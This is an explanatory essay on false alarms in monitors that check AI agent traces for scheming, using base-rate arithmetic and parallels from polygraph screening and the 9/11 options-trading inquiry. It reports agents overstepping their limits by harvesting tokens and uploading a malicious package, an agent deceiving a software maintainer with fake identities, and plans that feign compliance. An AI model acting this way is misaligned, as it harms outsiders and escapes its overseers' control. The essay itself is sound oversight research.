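# False alarms in monitoring AI agents for signs of scheming

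## What a monitor looks for and what counts as a false alarm

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions to carry out a task, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents often work faster than people can follow, so developers use monitors to check what they do. A monitor can be a program, another AI model or a human reviewer that reads the record of an agent's actions and flags whatever looks suspicious. Some monitors look for scheming, in which an AI pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. A false alarm is a flag on something other than what the monitor is looking for. Scheming seems to be rare, while odd behaviour by agents is common, so false alarms can outnumber true ones even when the monitor is good.

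### The agent, its trace and the credentials file

An agent's trace is the record of one run. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on finding faults in traces, divides a run into steps. In each step, the model writes some reasoning (the thought), issues a command (the action) and receives the result (the observation). The traces in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a set of 400 test scenarios for scheming, contain more, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the final reply. Many monitors have less information. A company may be unable to obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning, so the detector in *TraceAegis* (2025) needs only the log of tools the agent used, with their inputs, outputs and order.

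Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, which is a small program that checks whether other software works. Partway through, the agent copies a credentials file, which holds passwords and access keys, into its working folder. The agent may be collecting the keys for a hidden plan. It may have taken a clumsy shortcut because the test failed without a login and copying the file was the quickest fix. It may have misread an instruction to "use the project's settings" as including the keys. Or copying the file may be a normal step in the project's setup guide. The command in the trace is the same in all four cases.

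Real agents do things like this. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built for its coding agent. The incidents that prompted it include an agent that searched configuration files for other access tokens after a login error, and one that uploaded an engineer's token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributed the upload to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended. It lists three other reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake, a goal of the model's own (which Anthropic did not then see in practice), and prompt injection, where an outsider hijacks the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page. Prompt injection is a fifth possible explanation for the agent's behavior in the credentials file example.

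If the hidden plan is the right explanation, copying the file is covert preparation, an early step that is harmless in itself because nobody has yet misused a key. A monitor that waited for the misuse would have better evidence but less time to act on it. Later steps don't always reveal the plan either. In case studies that Anthropic published in 2026, the misconduct included altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, but an agent could also alter a record or mislabel a transcript by accident.

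### Unusual behaviour and behaviour that fits a description

Anomaly detection flags unusual behavior. Its builder collects records of ordinary runs, uses them to model what is normal, and sets the detector to flag anything that departs far enough from that model. Nobody has to describe the misconduct in advance, but the alarm is vague. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) makes this point about the same technique in computer security, where the output shows only that an observation deviates sufficiently from normal traffic. If agents had copied a credentials file in three of the last 10,000 test repairs, a detector might well flag the fourth instance, but the flag would show only that the behavior was rare.

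Most rare acts are innocent, because an agent can behave unusually in many ways and few of them involve scheming. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Combating Cyber Crimes* (2015) traced false alarms in network security to atypical behaviour that was in fact normal and authorised, and added that normal behaviour readily changes. An agent's normal behaviour presumably changes even faster, since a new model or tool can alter it overnight. The alarm threshold can also cause false alarms. For most measurements, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) flagged values at least two standard deviations from the average in the worrying direction. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of cases lie that far out in that direction, even when nothing is wrong.

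The alternative is a judge, usually a language model, that flags whatever matches a written definition. Ruan and colleagues' judge splits a trace into steps and scores each one against several criteria, including covert planning and the pursuit of long-term goals beyond the user's task. It has to cite evidence from the trace, and it combines the scores into a verdict. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent has more than twenty rules for blocking an action. One group of rules covers scanning credential stores for usable tokens, while a list of exceptions allows "standard credential flows". The copied file could fall under either the rules or the exceptions, depending on what the project normally requires and what the user asked for.

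Applying a definition still requires judgement. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, its monitor correctly identified the danger but misjudged consent, because the user had said something that sounded like approval but did not cover the act. A written definition also leaves out whatever its author failed to imagine, and anomaly detection is supposed to catch those cases.

A detector that flags unusual behavior can miss hostile acts that look ordinary. If every agent in a project copies the credentials file before running the tests, an agent that wants the keys for its own ends will leave the same trace as the others. Ruan and colleagues found agents making what they call dual-track plans, in which the agent appears to comply while pursuing a hidden objective. They also found covert actions with no sign of scheming in the written reasoning. If scheming were frequent in the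 detector's training records, the detector would also learn to treat it as normal.

### The measures

Most monitors give each trace a suspicion score and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The table shows what one monitor might do with 1,000 traces at one threshold. The numbers are invented, and the 2% share of scheming traces is probably far too high. "Innocent" here means only "not scheming".

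| | Scheming | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traces that are scheming, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, 16 of 65, or about 25%. People confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false, but in the table the first is 5% and the second is about 75%. This gap widens as real cases become rarer.

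False-positive rates vary widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. Anthropic's monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents. That rate is per action, not per trace, and one trace may contain hundreds of actions. The monitor's fast first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 overeager ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first had flagged lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%.

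Moving the threshold makes the same kind of trade: a lower one catches more real cases and more innocent ones. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that may have a hidden objective, handles this by fixing the tolerable false-positive rate first. Call that rate α. The threshold q is then set on harmless traces so that no more than a share α of them score above it, and the best monitor is the one that catches the most malicious traces under that limit:

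maximise P(score > q | malicious) subject to P(score > q | harmless) ≤ α.

In the table α is 0.05, and the quantity to maximise, the sensitivity, stands at 0.80.

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a random scheming trace scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 20 scheming and 980 innocent traces make 19,600 possible pairs. With an AUROC of 0.95, the scheming trace would score higher in 18,620 of them, counting ties as half. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC may still produce mostly false alarms.

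### Three kinds of false alarm

The 49 false alarms in the table may have little in common. In some, nothing was wrong. For example, the agent copied the credentials file because that was a step in the set-up guide. Boston and colleagues found a clear case of this kind when they ran their monitors on 220 runs of an early-stage system for auditing documents. One monitor flagged every run for missing documents, though none were missing. The test software had counted hidden system files as documents, which made the expected total twenty instead of ten.

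In other cases something did go wrong, but by mistake, because the agent misread its instructions or the software around it was faulty. Of the 10,453 findings in the same trial, 10,057 came from one monitor reacting to one defect, which made the system read every document as an invoice. Those findings were correct and useful for repairing the system, but they would have been worthless as evidence of a hidden plan. The system was also so faulty that the monitors could not tell runs with errors planted by the researchers from clean ones.

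The hardest false alarms to dismiss are those where the agent misbehaved knowingly but had no hidden long-term goal, as when it takes keys it has reason to think are off limits in order to make a test pass. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation. Yet when investigators paused copies of the run shortly after the model committed to the upload and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in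 up to about 88% of its answers. Anthropic judged the conduct reckless and the reasoning biased, but found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. An alarm for scheming on that run would therefore have been false, though still well worth having.

Some cases are hard to classify. Another model in the same assessment, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, which is partly a mistake and partly, as Anthropic concluded, recklessness. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a harder case. An agent working on a test challenge had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The deception was deliberate, but the agent was pursuing the task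 it had been given, and it deceived an outsider rather than its developer or user.

Whether such a case counts as scheming depends on the definition. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, including by deceiving any person or other agent. Under this definition, the fake identities would qualify if the goal was misaligned, which is in dispute. The paper also uses a broader category, "scheming-related", which includes misaligned behaviour that nobody tried to hide. The researchers searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted online and found 698 scheming-related incidents, so that figure is not a count of scheming alone.

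The number of false alarms depends on what the monitor is meant to find, even if the flags stay the same. Suppose that of the 65 alarms in the table, 30 fell on runs where nothing was wrong, 12 on errors, 7 on knowing misbehaviour for the sake of the task and 16 on scheming. If the monitor is meant to find scheming, 49 alarms are false. If it is meant to find any knowing misbehaviour, 42 are false. If it is meant to find anything that went wrong, only 30 are false, and precision rises from 25% to 54%. The base rate and sensitivity change too, because some of the unflagged traces also become real cases. Anthropic's coding monitor is supposed to block dangerous actions whichever of the four causes lies behind them, so an overeager search for access tokens is a true alarm for it but would be a false alarm for a scheming monitor. A precision figure therefore means little without a definition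 of what counted as a real case.

Financial investigators have long searched routine records for signs of hidden preparation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they examined earlier purchases of put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls. A well-timed trade, like a copied file, may have an ordinary motive that the record does not show, and some of these inquiries went as far as finding out who had traded and why. Authorities can use legal powers to question a trader and demand documents, but they cannot replay events under different conditions. An agent's answers are weaker evidence because they can depend on how a question is presented. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. But investigators can rerun an agent from any point in its trace with the evidence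 altered. When Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 no longer uploaded the package by its original route. These reruns can still mislead, because the trace may already contain the model's earlier misconduct, and the model may simply continue it.

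## Why most alarms about rare events are false

In the table above, 2% of the traces were scheming and about a quarter of the alarms were true. If scheming is much rarer, a far smaller share of the same monitor's alarms will be true, because there are fewer scheming traces to catch but about as many innocent ones to flag by mistake.

### The formula and a worked example

Write p for the base rate, t for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N traces, Np are scheming, and the monitor flags a share t of them, which makes Npt true alarms. The other N(1 − p) traces are innocent, and the monitor flags a share f of those, which makes N(1 − p)f false alarms. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms, and N cancels:

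precision = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. With the table's figures, it gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%, as before.

Suppose that a company's agents produce 10 million traces, of which 10 are scheming. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is lower than any of the rates quoted so far. It catches 9 of the 10 scheming traces and also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 innocent ones. So 9 of roughly 10,009 alarms are true, a precision of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

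Better sensitivity would hardly help. A monitor that caught all 10 would still have a precision of only 0.1%. For an alarm to have even odds of being true, the existing monitor, which catches 9, could raise only 9 false alarms. Its false-positive rate would have to be 9 in 9,999,990, or just under one in a million, which is about 1,100 times lower than it is now.

The formula is easier to interpret when written as odds:

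odds that a flagged trace is scheming = [p / (1 − p)] × (t / f).

Here t / f is 900, so an alarm raises the odds 900-fold, from about one in a million to about one in 1,100. An alarm can therefore be strong evidence of scheming and still probably be false.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied the same formula to detectors of prompt injection. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77% of attacked runs and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true. Most published tests don't show this problem because their samples contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks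 or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless runs being monitored. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. A monitor tested on routine work will probably raise more false alarms where agents often do unusual things for harmless reasons.

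### Intruders, spies and terrorists

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, one security officer and 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, so 20 of the million records came from intrusions. He then treated every 10 records as one event, which gave 100,000 events a day.

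At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 events, this site would have about one false alarm a day. A detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% would have 58%. At a rate of one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and the best possible precision would be 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate had to be below one in 100,000 events. Based on research on operators in power stations and factories, he thought most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

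He then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, and the anomaly detectors did worst. Some systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, though he left open whether they would do as well in real use. The share of false alarms from current agent monitors can also be near the level at which he expected operators to give up. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms in four test settings were for safe runs.

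The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, made a similar calculation about spies in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Department of Energy was using polygraphs, or lie detectors, to screen staff at its laboratories. The council assumed there were 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which was better than the research gave reason to expect. It calculated the results at two thresholds.

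| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly. The National Research Council judged polygraphs too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It advised agencies that used them anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation. The department later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it improves precision only if spies are more common among those still tested.

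After September 11, US agencies considered searching government and commercial records for patterns that might reveal terrorist planning. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued that this would fail. They began with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If all 300 million Americans took the test, it would detect 297,000 of the 300,000 who were ill, but nearly three million healthy people would also test positive and be sent for a biopsy. Terrorists are much rarer, so the ratio of false alarms to real ones would be worse.

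Their other objection, which does not depend on the arithmetic, is that major terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to provide a reliable pattern to learn. Companies, by contrast, can learn what credit card fraud looks like from thousands of examples a year. They argued that flagging anomalies instead could be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could take care to act normally. People who build monitors for scheming also have few real examples, although they can stage scenarios, as Ruan and colleagues did.

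Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects instead. US authorities had linked two of the September 11 hijackers to al-Qaeda before the attacks. Both men had California driving licences in their real names, and one was in the San Diego phone book. The hijackers also shared homes, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer account, so finding one could have led to others.

### Replies to the argument

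Critics of this argument accept the formula. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), US Senate testimony replying to Jonas and Harper, Kim Taipale calculated that a 99.9% accurate test for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people would raise 2,997 true alarms and about 300,000 false ones. He objected instead to the assumptions that one test would be run once on everybody and that everyone it flagged would suffer serious consequences.

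Real systems can check traces in stages. Suppose a second check is run only on the 10,009 flagged traces in the earlier example, and it catches 90% of scheming traces and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It would leave about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 7.5%. A third check of the same quality would leave about 7 true alarms and 1 false one. But this calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated errors. The first check has already wrongly flagged every innocent trace that reaches the second, so a similar model reading the same evidence would probably flag many more than 1% of them. Each stage also misses some scheming traces, and the three stages together miss 27% of them.

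Staged checking works in medicine when doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph had no such follow-up test, and it found no serious studies of screening for deception in stages. A human reader isn't a dependable final check either. If 1% of transcripts contained sabotage, only 1.6% of auditors' flags would be right at the error rates measured in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026).

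A second reply is that false alarms matter less when following them up takes little time or money. Jonas and Harper themselves accepted that marketers are wrong about more than 90% of the people they write to, because a wasted letter costs about a dollar. Reading a trace costs more than a letter but far less than a biopsy. At one minute each, the 10,009 alarms would take one person about 167 hours to read, roughly a month's work. At an hour each, they would take about five years. By contrast, automatically stopping the agent at every alarm would disrupt 10,000 jobs that involved no scheming. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about phone fraud. More false alarms may be justified when the response is to call a customer back before a large transfer than when it is to block routine calls.

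Precision also rises when the monitor searches where real cases are more common, because p in the formula is the base rate among the traces it reads. If the monitor in the example read only a group in which one trace in 1,000 was scheming, its precision would rise from 0.09% to 47%. Investigators can get this effect by following leads from known suspects or by selecting what Taipale called a "risk-adjusted" population. Unlike Jonas and Harper, he thought patterns could also define the group, because investigators can learn them from preparatory acts, such as identity theft and money transfers, that are much more common than attacks. For agents, the group might be traces in which the agent could reach passwords, or all the work of a model that had already schemed once. However, the monitor would miss any scheming outside the group.

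Links between cases can help too. In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) simulated 1,000 groups of five people, each group with a 2% chance of being guilty. A first pass gave each person a noisy suspicion score, and a second pass averaged it with the scores of the people linked to them. Members of a group were either all guilty or all innocent, and about half of the links were within a group, so averaging cancelled much of the noise. The second pass did better than the first at every threshold. However, the simulation assumed these links, and Jensen and colleagues said the method would barely help against someone acting alone. It could also go wrong if the first pass made the same mistake about every member of an innocent group.

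### Repeated looks and searches after the event

So far the monitor has given one verdict on each trace. Many monitors instead check an agent after every action, and a single flag is enough to send the whole trace for review. Suppose that each check wrongly flags an innocent action with probability f, and that the checks are independent. An innocent trace gets through k checks without a flag with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of at least one false flag is

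1 − (1 − f)^k.

If each check has a 0.1% false-positive rate, an innocent trace has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm after 100 checks and a 63% chance after 1,000. In the 10-million-trace example, running 100 checks per trace instead of one would raise false alarms from 10,000 to about 950,000. Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action for its coding monitor. At that rate, a third of innocent traces with 100 actions would contain at least one false alarm.

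In practice the checks are seldom independent. A trace that looks odd at one step often looks odd at the next for the same reason, so the same innocent traces collect several flags and the formula overstates how many are affected. Jensen and colleagues made this criticism of a well-known estimate by the Association for Computing Machinery, which warned that screening all Americans every month with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify three million people a year. The estimate assumes that most of the people wrongly flagged each month are new. If the system kept flagging the same people, the total could be as little as a tenth of that.

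*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested monitoring that scores an agent after each step. A model estimated the chance that the agent would get the right answer, and the system stopped the run if the estimate ever fell below 40%. This threshold was supposed to stop no more than 40% of the runs that would have succeeded, but on one set of questions it stopped 60% of them. Some of the excess may have come from poor estimates rather than repeated scoring.

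Sadhuka and colleagues' remedy was to record the worst score in each of a set of successful runs and choose a threshold that only the permitted share of those scores would cross. Because this measures whole runs, it works whether or not the steps are independent. On its own, the method was too cautious about stopping runs, catching only 36% of the failing ones while stopping 12% of the successful ones. When they also combined the evidence across steps, the system stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones, still within the limit.

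An analyst can make the same mistake after something has gone wrong. Suppose that an agent deletes a company's database, and an analyst checks its earlier traces for 200 possible warning signs, such as which files it opened and how often it retried a command. Each sign has a 1% chance of looking extreme in a month when the agent isn't scheming. On average, two will look extreme in such a month, and if the signs are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. An analyst who reports only the most striking sign, and calls it a one-in-a-hundred coincidence, ignores the other 199. Someone who browses the traces until something stands out has the same problem, and can't say how many signs they looked at.

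One way to address the selection problem is to choose the signals before looking at the data. Another is to compare the most extreme signal before the event with the most extreme signal in each of many uneventful months. The same problem arises with the airline options traded before September 11.

A search made after an attack can mislead even if it finds real culprits. In the days after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people in America who might have ties to terrorists. His eventual list of the 1,200 people he considered most threatening included five of the 19 hijackers. That looks far better than chance, but Jonas and Harper pointed out that more than 99% of the names were still false alarms, and that Asher was searching when the attackers and their methods were already known. His criteria included ethnicity and religion.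 The result is therefore weak evidence of what the same approach would have found in August 2001.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The figure of 10 scheming traces in 10 million is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Axelsson likewise called his own probabilities subjective. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so it makes sense to calculate it over a range of base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends. The table does this for a monitor with 90% sensitivity and three false-positive rates.

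| Share of traces that are scheming | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99.99% |

The base rate may also change with each new model. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models for misaligned behaviour in 35 purpose-built scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 62% of the time on average. These rates don't indicate how often the models misbehave in ordinary work, but differences this large are a reason not to assume that one model's base rate applies to the next.

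Scheming may also come in clusters, because thousands of agents can be copies of one model. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a new model schemes at all, and that if it does, it schemes in 1% of its traces. The average base rate is then one in 100,000, for which the table gives a precision of 0.9% if the monitor has a 0.1% false-positive rate. But the average describes neither case. If the model isn't scheming, 10 million traces produce about 10,000 alarms, all false. If it is scheming, they produce 90,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, about ten times the usual total. A new model's harmless habits could cause a similar jump, but the developer would still have good reason to read a sample of the flagged traces.

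Clustering also gives the monitor several chances to catch the same model. If one model produced all 10 scheming traces, a monitor that catches only 20% of such traces has an 89% chance of catching at least one, provided its misses are independent. A developer could then use a much stricter threshold and have fewer false alarms. But copies of a model may hide their scheming in the same way, so a monitor that misses one trace could miss all 10.

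A monitor with low precision can still be useful. The 10,009 flagged traces in the example include 9 scheming ones, whereas the same number chosen at random would include 0.01 on average. Taipale used the marketing term "lift" for this kind of improvement over chance, and argued that even a modest lift helps investigators use their time better. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, similarly concluded that when failed runs are rare, monitors that look for them should rank runs for people to review. The benefit depends on reviewers recognising the 9 real cases, which may be harder after they have dismissed thousands of false alarms.

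## What investigators found behind the suspicious trades before September 11

On September 6, 2001, traders bought an unusual number of put options on the parent company of United Airlines. Puts outnumbered call options, which gain value when a share price rises, by more than 20 to 1. On September 10, puts on the parent of American Airlines outnumbered calls by 6 to 1. The next day hijackers seized two planes from each airline. When the stock markets reopened on September 17, United's shares fell 43% and American's 40%, and the puts became very profitable.

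Newspapers soon reported the unusual trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Options Exchange Joins Trading Probe* repeated figures from Bloomberg News. Three trading days before the attacks, volume in United Airlines puts had reached 285 times its average, and on the day before, volume in American Airlines options had reached 60 times its daily average. Puts on Morgan Stanley, a bank that occupied 22 floors of one of the World Trade Center towers, had traded at 25 times their usual volume. Even then, some analysts offered an ordinary explanation, which was that the economy was in a slump and share prices had been falling faster in September. Investors could therefore have bought puts heavily with or without advance knowledge of the attacks. Economists later tried to measure how unusual the trading was, but investigators could find out who had bought the options and ask them why.

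### How the inquiry worked

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began investigating on September 12. Five days later it agreed to lead a joint inquiry with the FBI. More than 40 SEC employees worked on the inquiry at various times, and the stock and options exchanges ran their own investigations. The fullest public account is *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, written by the staff of the 9/11 Commission.

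The agencies first worked out how someone who knew about the attacks in advance might have tried to profit. That person could have bought puts or sold shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. They could also have bought shares in defence and security companies, or sold large holdings in companies that the attacks would hurt. The search therefore covered airlines, insurers, financial firms, defence and security companies, travel businesses, and firms with large operations near the World Trade Center. According to the SEC (2004), it included more than 9.5 million transactions, in the securities of 103 companies and in 32 funds and indices. The National Security Archive, a research group that later obtained the SEC's internal report, gives the period as August 20 to September 11.

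A search this wide was bound to turn up oddities, as it would for the analyst checking 200 warning signs. Covering 135 companies, funds and indices over 15 trading days means looking at 2,025 daily records. If 1% of those looked extreme for ordinary reasons, that would be about 20. The breadth of the search is a weaker explanation for the airline options, because United and American are the first companies anyone would have checked.

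The investigators looked for accounts that had made money from the attacks, obtained documents and, where they thought it appropriate, interviewed the trader. According to the Commission's staff, the SEC referred to the FBI any trade that had profited substantially from the attacks, a much lower threshold than it would normally use for a criminal referral. It accepted very low precision to gain sensitivity.

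The searches also overlapped, so a trade missed in one might turn up in another. Besides the transaction records, the SEC obtained reports showing who held large numbers of options, regardless of when they had bought them. It also asked 20 of the largest brokerage firms to check with their own trading desks, and asked the industry's trade association to ask its members to do the same.

### What cleared the trades

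A single U.S. investment adviser, which managed hedge funds worth $5.3 billion, had bought 95% of the United puts traded on September 6. Its chief executive and the trader who placed the order told the SEC that they had made the decision themselves, without prompting from a client. They expected airline shares to fall, partly because recent departure figures suggested that airlines were carrying fewer passengers, and partly because American Airlines had just released poor business news.

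The adviser's other trades supported this explanation. Between September 6 and 10, it sold several airlines' shares short. But on September 10 it also bought 115,000 shares in American Airlines because it thought the price already reflected the bad news. Anyone who knew that hijackers would seize two of the airline's planes the next morning would be very unlikely to have bought them. The FBI investigated separately and came to the same conclusion as the SEC.

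The SEC traced much of the September 10 surge in American Airlines puts to *Options Hotline*, a California newsletter. On Sunday, September 9, the newsletter had advised its subscribers by email and fax to buy a particular put on American, which it described as "under pressure". The SEC interviewed 28 people who bought puts of that type the next day, and 26 of them gave the newsletter as their reason. Another 27 buyers were on its subscriber list. Nearly all of these purchases followed from one recommendation, so they were not independent signs of a coordinated plan. The remaining question was why the newsletter's author had recommended the put, and he explained his analysis to the SEC.

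On September 7, a New York hedge fund bought more than a third of that day's United puts. It had also sold United calls, another bet that pays off if the price drops. The fund managed $2 billion and used a complex computer-driven strategy. It also owned 29,000 United shares, which it would have sold beforehand if it had expected the attacks. It lost $29,000 on them for every dollar the price fell, while its options gained. When the market reopened, these positions together lost $85,000.

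A large purchase of puts on the insurer AIG had a similar explanation. The buyer managed a fund that held 4.2 million AIG shares, bought long before at a much lower price. Selling them would have created a huge tax bill, so the manager bought puts to protect against a fall in their price. The puts made a substantial profit after the attacks, but the fund lost more on its shares.

One offshore investor made $5 million by shorting a fund that tracked a major US share index shortly before the attacks and closing the position afterwards. The SEC asked the authorities in a European country for help, and they identified the investor as a very wealthy European who often bet against the US market. The investor had lost $8 million on such bets in the previous six months, and so was still about $3 million down after the September profit.

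The FBI also received tips that had nothing to do with the options. *FBI Briefing on Trading* (2003), by Doug Greenburg of the Commission's staff, records what FBI agents told him about them. One informant alleged that an investment company held $100 million for Osama bin Laden. The account belonged to other members of the bin Laden family, began with $6 million and was never worth more than $8 million. Another tip concerned a man of Lebanese descent who had once worked for a Saudi bank in London and who bought 5,000 shares in a facial recognition company on September 10. He told the London police that his broker had recommended the shares, and an FBI agent believed the Bureau had corroborated this, though he couldn't remember how. The man was worth about $10 million, so the purchase was small for him.

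In most of these cases, investigators cleared the trade by looking at the trader's whole position and history. A put option on its own could equally belong to a terrorist's accomplice, a pessimist or a shareholder insuring against a loss, but the rest of the account can show which is more likely. The alarm made foreknowledge seem more likely, and a fact such as the purchase of American Airlines shares made it seem less likely again.

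An overall loss is the strongest evidence against foreknowledge, because the two are hard to reconcile and a trader could hardly have invented the loss afterwards. A long habit of betting against the market is weaker evidence. It shows that the September bet was normal for that investor, but a habitual speculator could also receive a tip. A stated motive is weaker still unless something supports it, as the dated newsletter did for the buyers of American Airlines puts.

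If an agent copies a credentials file, an investigator can likewise check everything else the agent did in that run, including whether it used the keys. The investigator can also check how often agents on the same project copy the file when nothing is wrong.

### Gaps in the inquiry

Greenburg's memo shows that the checks were sometimes less thorough than the published account suggests. By September 21 the SEC had found 29 accounts that had profited, some through positions opened as early as February 2000. It referred two of them to the FBI that day. In the first, the buyers had bought 56,000 shares in Stratesec, a security company, between September 6 and 10, and its price rose sharply when trading resumed. In the second, a Florida resident had sold 2,000 United shares short on September 6.

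The FBI interviewed none of these people. It looked into their backgrounds, found no links to terrorism and closed both leads. The Florida trader had also shorted the stock of two telephone companies, which suggests a general bet on falling prices. The memo gives no reason for the Stratesec purchase. It notes only that the buyers had not sold their shares and that the FBI had found nothing adverse about them. A clean background makes a link to al-Qaeda less likely, but it doesn't explain why someone traded on a particular day.

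On September 27 the FBI's Chicago office reported an interview with a market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell, who had handled several large orders for United puts just before the attacks. The dealer insisted the trades were suspicious, despite what regulators were saying. The head of the FBI team told Chicago to send the traders' names to New York so that agents there could question them. Two New York agents conducted 25 to 30 interviews, mostly with hedge funds and other institutions, and found nothing suspicious. The released memo doesn't link the dealer's orders to particular interviews. A market maker knows better than most people what a normal order looks like, but usually doesn't see the customer's other holdings, and information about those holdings cleared the largest United trades.

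The New York agents worked from what they called a "boiled down" spreadsheet supplied by the SEC, so they depended on the SEC's choice of leads. Nobody asked them to investigate offshore accounts, though the SEC pursued at least one through a foreign government. For commodities and US Treasury securities, the FBI accepted the futures regulator's conclusions without checking them. According to one press story, a German company was recovering data from damaged hard drives found at the World Trade Center, and the data would show a rush of suspicious transactions on the morning of the attacks. The agents had not heard of the recovery effort, and one who had been at the site thought it extremely unlikely that any drive had survived.

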